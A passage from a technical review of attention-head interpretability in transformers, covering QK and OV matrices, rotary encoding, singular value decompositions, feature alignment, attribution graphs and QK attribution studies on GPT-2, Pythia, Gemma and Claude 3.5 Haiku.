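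They then replaced σ with a constant in one layer at a time while fine-tuning the model. This made the estimates exact but left the loss slightly higher (3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned with normalisation). The algebra describes the resulting model more accurately, but that model differs slightly from the original.

Some newer models also normalise the queries and keys. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which each head divides a query by the root mean square of its entries, multiplies it by learned weights, and does the same for keys. The score then depends on the lengths of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j as well as on W_QK, so the product alone isn't enough to calculate it. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that lengthening a token's vector then leaves the score unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant in the formula. Without this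 normalisation, doubling A's vector in the toy head would raise C's score for it from 4 to 8.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) changes W_QK more fundamentally. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on the distance between them. According to *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), it has become the default in many language models. For a query and key τ positions apart, the matrix is

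W_QK,τ = W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K,

where R_τ is the rotation for that distance. A head therefore has a different QK table for every distance.

Suppose a head has two dimensions, and a matching query and key score 4 before any rotation. If the rotation is one radian per position, the score at distance τ is 4 cos τ, or about 2.2, −1.7 and −4.0 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. At 0.001 radians per position, the score is still 3.98 at a distance of 100. Real heads combine fast and slow rotations. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* cites evidence that Gemma-7B uses fast rotations for heads that attend by position and slow ones to carry meaning. The OV table doesn't change with distance, but it would if the values were rotated too, as *RoVE* (2026) proposes.

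In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. They then plotted how strongly pairs of query and key pieces interact at each distance between tokens. For one pair, both active on more than 96% of tokens, the interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, as expected of a previous-token head.

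The pair had the same effect in several heads of the layer, and removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. The products for a single head would have shown only part of this mechanism.

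## Which directions in a head's matrices carry meaning?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into steps that each read one direction and write another. For a matrix M,

M = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Step k of applying M to a vector x takes the dot product of x with v_k, multiplies it by σ_k and writes the result in direction u_k. The singular values σ_k are never negative and are usually listed from largest to smallest. The u_k are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, as are the v_k. In GPT-2 small, each head's W_QK and W_OV have at most 64 non-zero singular values.

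W_QK doesn't write anything, so both of its directions read. Before scaling, the attention score is

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j),

where u_k reads the position that attends and v_k reads the position that it might attend to.

In the toy head from earlier, W_QK has one non-zero singular value, 4, which pairs C on the query side with A on the key side. W_OV also has one, 3, which pairs A as input with B as output. The eigenvalues of W_OV, which are used to test for copying, are all zero, but its non-zero singular value still reflects the connection from A to B.

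The decomposition isn't always unique. Suppose the toy head had a second rule, that B attends to C, also with strength 4. SVD could return either the pairs C–A and B–C, or (C+B)/√2 with (A+C)/√2 and (C−B)/√2 with (A−C)/√2, because both sets add up to the same matrix. If the strengths were 4 and 3.9, SVD would return the two rules. But adding 0.1 to the entries for C attending to C and B attending to A would then rotate each singular vector by about 32 degrees.

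### Singular vectors as lists of tokens

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black took the singular vectors of GPT-2's W_OV and MLP matrices, multiplied each by the unembedding, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. Many of the lists had a clear theme. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, separate vectors gave words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, words for fire and ice appeared at opposite ends of the same direction. The first singular vector usually gave only very common words, and random matrices gave lists with no theme.

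Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found a theme in roughly 70–80% of them. These labels were noisy and probably too generous. When they labelled some of the directions by hand, the share with a theme fell towards the end of the list, but in GPT-3's labels it did not.

One objection from readers was the instability described above, to which the two replied that the singular values in their example were fairly well spaced. Another reader pointed out that SVD also gives themed lists when applied to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. A coherent list might therefore reflect which words tend to occur together more than what the model does with them. SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, so it will miss some features if a model stores many of them in superposition.

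On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction lowered that word's probability more than removing other directions did. But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The method also had little success with W_QK, perhaps because those matrices often match positions or syntax, which a list of tokens can't represent. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the same decomposition to MLP weights to avoid training an SAE.

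### Channels between heads

Another way to interpret a singular vector is to find which later heads read it. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) does this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier work found that a "mover" head copies a name to the output, and that several "inhibition" heads stop it from attending to the repeated name.

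The composition score from Elhage and colleagues compares whole matrices. Here it was too noisy to be useful, since heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each inhibition head's W_OV into its 64 singular components and scored each component against the mover head's W_QK. In one head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average.

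They tested each component by setting its singular value to zero. Removing the highest-scoring component generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, though it had little effect in one of the four inhibition heads. They also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of its component's output direction. Changing the multiple changed whether the mover head attended less to the first or second name, regardless of which name was repeated. The direction therefore seems to encode a name's position in the list rather than the name itself.

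Interventions on a single direction can be misleading, so Merullo and colleagues also swapped this part of the activations between nearly identical prompts. The difference between the two names' logits fell by 97.5%, and the model's answer switched in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work gave −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for the task gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel is clearly important, but it is only part of the mechanism.

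The same channel may explain why GPT-2 struggles with longer lists. In one test, the model had to name the item missing from a second copy of a list. Setting three inhibition components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on three-item lists. This suggests that the model can represent positions in a list better than it can choose between them, though the method isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing the answer's position first.

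The method found low-dimensional channels for Q- and V-composition, but not for the K-composition between previous-token and induction heads. It also relied on knowing in advance which heads interact. So it wasn't yet clear why singular vectors should match features, or how often they do.

### When should singular vectors match features?

SVD uses no information about features, and its directions must be perpendicular, while features in superposition aren't. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied whether singular vectors match features in a toy model where they could observe both.

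Their model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, and each token is the sum of the features present in it. They train the model to recover the features from each token, and they train an attention head to attend from a query token to a key token when the query token contains one feature of a chosen pair and the key token contains the other.

Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. With a head that had to detect one pair of features, W_QK ended up with one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others. The result also held with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect. When the pairs differed in importance, the most important ones aligned first.

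A theorem explains the case with one pair. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in a query token, and the columns of Y those that can occur in a key token. Ideally, W_QK would give a score of 1 to the pair x₁, y₁ and 0 to every other pair, so that XᵀW_QK Y has a single 1 in its corner. Multiplying by X on the left and Yᵀ on the right gives

Σ_X W_QK Σ_Y = x₁y₁ᵀ, where Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ.

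This leads to the matrix

W_QK = α (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where α sets the strength. It has rank one, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. These are "whitened" features, corrected for their overlap with the other features.

By the theorem, this matrix is the unique best solution for a head trained to reproduce its attention patterns. If two heads give the same attention patterns, their scores can differ only by a constant in each row. Subtracting one key's score from another's in the same row removes the constant, and because the tokens vary in every direction, the two matrices must be equal.

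However, the proof assumes that the whitened matrix is the training target. When there are more features than dimensions, a head usually can't give exactly 1 to one pair and 0 to all the others, so the whitened matrix is a reasonable stand-in for that goal. The theorem doesn't show that heads in language models have such a target.

Whitening can change a feature's direction considerably. In the earlier probe example, "cat" was (1, 0) and "happy" was (0.6, 0.8). If these are the only two features, whitening "cat" gives (1, −0.75), which is the ideal probe from that example. A head that detects "cat" would therefore have a singular vector about 37 degrees away from the cat feature. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X recovers the feature, but only if one already knows Σ_X.

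The alignment is exact if the features are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in all directions and Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix. The features don't have to be perpendicular. The three features in the superposition example are 120 degrees apart and have Σ_X = 1.5 I, so whitening changes only their length.

A second theorem applies only to features that are nearly isotropic, and GPT-2's don't seem to be. The theorem requires a measure of deviation from isotropy to be below 0.5. Franco and colleagues used SAE features to estimate this measure for GPT-2 and got values from 10 to 55 across the layers.

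To see what happens at such values, they froze the toy model's features, stretched them along a random direction by a comparable amount and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). That is far closer than chance, but not close enough to treat features and singular vectors as interchangeable. The test was also somewhat favourable, because the features the head had to detect were perpendicular before the stretching.

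A head may also need to detect more features than it has dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, the least important features shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value, while most of the other vectors still matched one feature each.

### Signs of alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Franco and colleagues could not test alignment directly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they tested one of its consequences. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features align with singular vectors, then only a few terms in the sum over k should be large. Since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, they first subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended one.

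They ran this test on Pythia-160M at many points during training, using heads that earlier work had identified as important for the name task. The sums became much sparser as training went on, and by the end one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative score. In GPT-2, a small number was also enough for most of the heads tested.

The sparsity depends on the directions of the singular vectors, not just on a few singular values being much larger than the rest. Franco and colleagues found that it disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values the same. Some of the largest terms even came from the smallest singular values, because each term also depends on the tokens. For example, a singular value of 0.5 with readings of 4 and 4 contributes 8, while a singular value of 4 with readings of 1 and 1 contributes 4.

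This is only indirect evidence of alignment. A singular vector could produce the same sparse sum if it pointed along a mixture of features that usually occur together, or along a direction that many features share. Franco and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. The count of one to four vectors may also make the sums look simpler than they are, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, the terms 5, 4, −3 and −2 add up to 4, and the first term alone is enough to reach that total. A separate measure based on the absolute sizes of the terms also showed increasing sparsity, so cancellation can't explain the whole result. Some heads weren't very sparse, and the test covered only one task.

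Other work suggests which singular vectors to look at. Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the paired singular vectors of W_QK in vision transformers represent interacting features, such as one in an image patch and another in the patch it attends to. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a few of the top singular vectors held most of the interactions in a vision transformer. But *Small Singular Values Matter* compared transformer weights with random matrices and found signs of learning among both the largest and the smallest singular values. Reading only the top few therefore seems risky, at least in language models.

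### Tracing why a head attended

If singular vectors are good candidates for features, researchers can use them to trace where a head's attention came from. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella began doing this in 2024 and published a fuller method in 2025. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where one attends to the other.
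2. Split the residual stream at each token into the outputs of the earlier heads, the earlier MLP layers and the embedding.
3. Project each output onto each singular vector of the head's W_QK. Every combination of an output and a singular vector is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
5. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.
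6. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that sent the removed signals.

The 2025 version chose components and singular vectors separately and used a linear approximation of attention. The new version considers them together and recalculates the softmax after every removal. This made its graphs much smaller on the name task.

| Model | Connections per prompt, 2025 method | Connections per prompt, 2026 method | Signals that passed the interpretability test |
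|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model used the text that activated each signal most to write a description of it, and a judge model used the description to tell such text from random text. A signal passed if the judge did significantly better than chance, so some of the passing descriptions may still be vague. The share of signals that passed is lowest in the largest model.

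Gemma-2 2B correctly completed the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, an MLP layer added a signal at "is" that directed a later head toward geographic associations. That head attended to "Dallas" and moved information about Austin to the end of the prompt.

The method selects signals whose removal weakens the attention, so it does more than list correlations. But it chooses them greedily, and a different set might have the same effect. It also can't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal. In the Dallas example, it finds the layer whose signal directed the head's attention, but doesn't show how that layer computed the signal.

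The method needs only one run of the model and handles rotary position encoding, which had prevented Merullo and colleagues from scoring Q- and K-composition in newer models. It applies the rotations to the tokens' vectors rather than to W_QK, so each head keeps a single set of singular vectors.

### Starting from a chosen property

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a property that the researcher has chosen and look for the part of a head that compares it. For each query q, they find one key k⁺ that matches it on that property and another, k⁻, that doesn't. The two keys are the same in all other respects. They then compute

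ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ.

Suppose the first entry of each query and key records colour and the second records shape, both as 1 or −1. The product of the colour entries is 1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. If colour and shape are independent, the other products average to zero, so ΔC has a 2 in the top-left entry and zeros elsewhere. Its singular vectors identify the colour direction in the queries and in the keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

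This method also uses SVD, but on a matrix that comes from data, so it doesn't assume that the singular vectors of the weights are meaningful. It assumes instead that the researcher has picked a property the head uses and can find examples that differ only in that property.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads trained to find an item by matching two hidden variables. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. They then swapped only the parts the method had identified between two keys. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from one item to the other, whereas swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

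When the head had too few dimensions, it put the two variables in superposition, and the method no longer recovered their true sizes. Even with enough dimensions, the head often split a variable into independent parts. So although the method can find where a head stores a property we have named, the head may not represent it as a single unit.

They also used the method on Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In heads that pick out the items of a requested kind from a list, they found low-dimensional parts of the queries and keys for categories. They also found low-dimensional parts for the features that models use to track which things in a text belong together.

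### More pieces than dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues found the distributed previous-token mechanism described earlier using a decomposition that doesn't require directions to be perpendicular. Like SVD, their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces u_c v_cᵀ that each read one direction and write one direction. But it can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions and, unlike SVD, can return directions that overlap, so it could in principle find both "cat" and "happy" in the example above.

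This freedom leaves countless ways to split a matrix. The method chooses between them by assuming that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token. Training favours as few important pieces as possible, while requiring that removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the model's output much. Some of these combinations are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

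The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available for the 67-million-parameter model, and on average only 205 mattered at any one token. In the second attention layer, it used just 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, although the layer's six heads have 768 query dimensions between them. Making more pieces available barely changed how many it used, which suggests that it wasn't creating ever narrower pieces just because more were available.

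The original model had a loss of 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all the pieces included, 2.84 with the unimportant ones reduced by random amounts, and 3.02 with only the clearly important ones kept. The original model had reached about that last level after 8% of its training, so the decomposition leaves out a good deal of what the model learned. The decomposition was also fairly robust to a weak adversary but failed completely against a stronger one, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

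Some of the pieces are easy to interpret. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts strongly with a key piece for the word "it" and another for words such as "there". The query piece usually matters to the output only when "it" or a word like "there" came earlier, as in "it is" or "there seems". Most of this interaction takes place in one head, with a little in another. The detector is fairly crude, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

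## Why did the head attend to that token?

The directions in W_QK show what a head can match in general. To explain a particular answer, researchers often draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on a single prompt, and its edges measure how much each feature contributes to later features or to the logits. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, drew such graphs for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the input.

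### What a frozen attention pattern hides

Softmax isn't linear, so the effect of one feature on another can depend on everything else in the text. To get a single number for each edge, Ameisen and colleagues recorded the attention patterns and normalisation denominators on the prompt and treated them as constants. The graph can then show that a feature at one position affected a feature at another, but not why any head attended there.

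Leaving out why a head attended to a token hardly matters on some prompts, but on others it omits the main step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. This shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues could explain more in a two-layer model, by showing that an induction head finds the token that followed the previous "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph might be a step backwards here, and they call the graphs for many such prompts essentially useless.

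Later work often still freezes the attention patterns because this makes the calculation much simpler. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes them and uses the open-source program circuit-tracer.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They start by using an SAE to write the residual streams at the two positions as sums:

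x_i = Σ_p a_p v_p + b + ε_i and x_j = Σ_q c_q v_q + b + ε_j.

Here a_p and c_q are the activations of the features at the attending and attended positions, and v_p and v_q are the features' vectors. The SAE's bias is b, and the errors ε_i and ε_j are whatever it failed to reconstruct. Putting both sums into the formula for the attention score gives

s_ij = (1/√d) [ Σ_p Σ_q a_p c_q v_pᵀ W_QK v_q + Σ_p a_p v_pᵀ W_QK (b + ε_j) + Σ_q c_q (b + ε_i)ᵀ W_QK v_q + (b + ε_i)ᵀ W_QK (b + ε_j) ].

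The double sum contains every pair of features, and each other term contains at least one bias or error. All the terms add up to exactly the score, because the errors include everything the features leave out.

Suppose the toy head from earlier attends from a position that contains C + 0.5B to one that contains 0.8A + 0.6B. With no biases or errors, the score has four terms.

| Query feature | Key feature | Product of activations | Entry in W_QK | Contribution |
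|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 1 × 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | B | 1 × 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The whole score of 3.2 comes from pairing C with A. Someone who saw only which features were active might have guessed that the head matches B with B, since B is present at both positions. If the SAE had found only 0.7A at the attended position, the list would show 2.8 for C with A and 0.4 for C with the error.

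As Liu and Deng point out, v_pᵀ W_QK v_q depends only on the weights, so one can also calculate it without any text. A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, does this for layer 13 of a Gemma 2 model, using an SAE with about 16,000 features, which gives over 250 million possible feature pairs for each head. A single prompt involves far fewer, but 100 active features at each position would still give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore sort the terms by size and read the largest.

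Normalisation and rotary position encoding complicate both this calculation and the products of a head's weights. Kamath and colleagues replace normalisation with a linear approximation.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied an earlier version of the method to an induction head in GPT-2 small. In the example, "WebM" appears twice, and the model has to predict "M" after the second "Web". The largest contributions to the head's score came from "Web" features in the query and "the previous token was Web" features in the key. These are the X and prev(X) in Olah's account of induction heads.

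Ge and colleagues also studied a head that helps track whether text is inside brackets. It attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because a constant bias interacts with the bracket features, an effect that a list of feature pairs alone would not show.

### Which heads carry a link?

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if the head affected the answer. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues calculate the part of the link that passes through attention as

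Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) A^h_ts,

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations and A^h_ts is the attention that head h pays from the target's position to the source's. Each head's term is its share of the link, which they call its head loading.

Suppose the source is A with activation 0.8, the target is B with activation 1, and the toy head attends to the source with a weight of 0.9. The head's share is 0.8 × 1 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.16. A second head with the same W_OV but an attention weight of 0.1 has a share of 0.24. The first head accounts for 90% of the link, so its score is the one to split into feature pairs.

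This works only for features one layer apart. Across more layers, information can pass through several heads in sequence, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so there are 13 routes through it, including the one that skips the heads. Over five layers, that gives about 371,000 routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and drawing edges only between features in neighbouring layers, so no edge can pass through a chain of heads. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge.

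The drawback is that links through the MLP layers are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders. The edges depend on gradients at one input, so they may not hold on other prompts. Kamath and colleagues also tried using features learned from the attention layers to cut the links, but the reconstruction errors built up across layers until they dominated the graph.

### Finding Aunt Sally

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of heads carried the links from the first "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions suggested that they combined two rules, one directing attention to names in general and the other specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle.

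To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high shares, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys. This changed where the heads attended without directly changing what they would copy. When they removed the features, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that the features guide where the heads attend as a group, though it doesn't separate the contributions of individual heads.

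For this to work, an earlier head must have passed the "Sally" position the information that "Aunt" came before it. The attention scores of the heads that did so came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This evidence, which comes from attribution rather than intervention, suggests that a head that acts as a previous-token head on this prompt may be matching names with titles as well as positions. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work, although it should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

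The model can also use several matches at once. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, while "name of an aunt or uncle" matches itself. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. A single outer product couldn't produce this pattern, because giving both matches a large score would also give at least one mixed pair a large score. The interaction therefore has a rank of at least 2, and smaller contributions from other pairs complicate it further.

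The method also helped explain how Haiku completes a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small") with "grand" ("big"). A limited set of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". Reducing the "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Reducing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. So the heads' attention depended on both the request for an opposite and the presence of an adjective.

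### Choosing an answer in a multiple-choice question

Haiku also answered "In what year did World War II end?", with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865 labelled A, B and C. The original attribution graph showed that information about "B" led to the answer "B". Ameisen and colleagues had found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the graph couldn't show how the model used them to select an option.

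QK attribution showed that the heads that fetched the answer had a constant bias in the query. This bias matched "correct answer" features in the key, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context. Features that indicated a multiple-choice question made this tendency stronger.

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by reducing the "correct answer" features on the tokens for option B. In further runs, they also added these features to the tokens for A or C. The model's answer changed with the features, so they consider the mechanism confirmed.

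This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it works out that 1945 is correct. The graph traces the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hide the inputs from other positions, so the attribution stops there.

### Do "banana" and "yellow" agree?

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the mechanism they expected, in which the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

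In a statement about the colour of a banana, two sets of heads can attend from the colour to "banana". Concordance heads attend when the two match, and discordance heads attend when they don't. In a concordance head, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. A discordance head has the opposite signs. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV matrix helps produce a feature for plausible properties of things, whereas a discordance head helps produce a feature for statements that don't fit.

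The original graph would have been especially misleading here. The features at "banana" that fed into the two results were fairly similar and often generic, such as features for nouns after descriptive words. The heads that carried these features clearly differed between the two results.

To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the heads' queries on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In other experiments, scaling even one head's output could reverse the answer, and changing several heads together had a stronger effect.

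Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an answer has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear conflict is enough to reject it. That would explain the difference, but the two kinds of head might simply differ in strength.

The weights give a separate reason to think that these heads compare properties. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then

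vᵀ W_QK v = λ‖v‖²,

so having v at both positions raises the score when λ is positive and lowers it when λ is negative. Suppose one direction is 1 for yellow and −1 for red, and "banana" has a value of 1 on it. A head with an eigenvalue of 2 for that direction gives "yellow" a score of 2 and "red" a score of −2. With an eigenvalue of −2, the scores are reversed.

This check doesn't use SAE features, so wrong feature labels can't explain its result. But it shows only a general tendency to reward or penalise matches, and it doesn't identify colour as one of the properties that the heads compare. Eigenvalues can also fail to reveal a match. The toy head matches C with A, but all the eigenvalues of its W_QK are zero because C and A are different directions.

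The same heads seem to check sums. When asked whether 18+5=23, Haiku answers "Yes", and the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". The query contains features for numbers that are five apart, which match the "5". If 18+5 is changed to 18+6, these features lower the concordance heads' scores and raise those of the discordance heads. As in the banana example, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the right answer and then compared it with 23.

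A head's behaviour on two kinds of question is still a narrow basis for naming it. Kamath and colleagues say their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied, and that they don't expect it to do only that on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a tool for looking at heads over a much wider range of text.

### SAEs trained on attention outputs

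QK attribution uses features of the residual stream, which contains the outputs of every kind of layer. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues instead looked for features in the attention layer alone. They took each head's weighted average of values, before multiplication by W_O, concatenated the averages from all the heads in a layer, and trained an SAE on the resulting vectors.

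Because the heads stay in separate slots, each feature's vector divides into one piece per head. Kissane and colleagues estimate a head's share of a feature by dividing the length of its piece by the sum of the pieces' lengths. If one piece has length 3, another has length 1 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 75%. Unlike a head loading, this number comes from the SAE's weights and is the same for every prompt.

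A second calculation shows where a feature's activation came from on a particular text. Before the SAE's ReLU, the activation is a bias plus a sum of contributions from each head and position. If the attention pattern is held fixed, this sum gives the amount each earlier token contributed.

| Model | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97%, average 80% |
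| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The last column comes from people's judgements of 30 random features per layer, so the figures for single layers are imprecise. The loss figures compare the SAE with zero ablation. If deleting the layer's output raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 and using the SAE's version raised it to 3.1, the SAE would score 80%. If deleting the layer's output raises the loss a lot, an SAE can therefore score high and still make the model noticeably worse.

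One feature in a two-layer model was active when "board" should come next by induction, for example at the second "black" in a text that had already mentioned a blackboard. Kissane and colleagues searched a million tokens for places where this pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. They found 68, and "board" was clearly not the right prediction in those cases. Other features tracked local context, such as being inside a question, or broader topics, such as pets. The researchers also used the features to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles.

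These features label what an attention layer outputs, but they don't explain why the head attended to a particular token. The calculation over earlier tokens requires a frozen attention pattern, as in the original attribution graphs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added attention-output features to attribution graphs in *Progress on Attention* and found them only moderately useful. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

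Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn features from the attention patterns. Their method lets the first query feature interact only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on, which avoids searching through every possible pair. But in almost every version, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more features didn't improve it. Some features were easy to interpret, such as one for induction on surnames. With one-dimensional features, though, the method couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately while keeping only a few features active. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that such features may be too simple to describe attention well.

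### Tracing attention in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs that include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a tool for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. The tool uses work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that replaces both the attention and MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention replacement, Lorsa, which is designed to split attention into smaller, more readable parts.

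Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that a user can click on one of these parts to see which query and key features contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. This makes QK attributions much easier to explore. However, these attributions describe the replacement layer's attention, so they explain the original model only to the extent that the replacement works the same way.

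Lee and colleagues split the scores of the original heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using properties they had chosen in advance. Their prompts listed objects in boxes and then asked, for example, which box contained the jam. A head could find the right box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. They divided the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and multiplied each by the keys:

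score = order part + identity part + unexplained part.

Swapping both the identity and order parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. In the head shown, identity seems to contribute more to the scores than order. This may be partly because the identity part has more dimensions (usually nine or ten, compared with two or three). If the two parts overlap, the result also depends on which one is taken out first.

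This approach has the advantage of showing the unexplained part for every token. In the example head, the scores also reveal small mistakes, such as an order match for the wrong box, that would be hard to see after softmax. But an SAE can find a match that nobody was looking for.

### Competition, errors and compensation

A QK attribution explains one token's score, but the attention that token receives also depends on the scores of the other tokens. In the worked example, the attended position has a score of 3.2. If the only other positions both score 0, it gets 92% of the attention. If one of them contains A alone, that position scores 4, and the original position's share falls to 31%. The list of feature pairs for the original position is the same in both cases.

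A bias that adds the same large amount to every token's score can also top every list without affecting the attention. Explaining why the head attended to a particular token therefore requires comparing the lists for different positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate all of these lists, including the negative terms, but they still have to look for the important differences by hand. The tracing method of Franco and colleagues handles this more directly, since it counts a signal only if it favours the attended token over its competitors.

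The errors are a more basic problem, because we can measure a term that contains ε but can't interpret it. Errors can dominate when a prompt is unlike the text used to learn the features. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. Adding the attention scores wouldn't help much, since they would contain the same errors.

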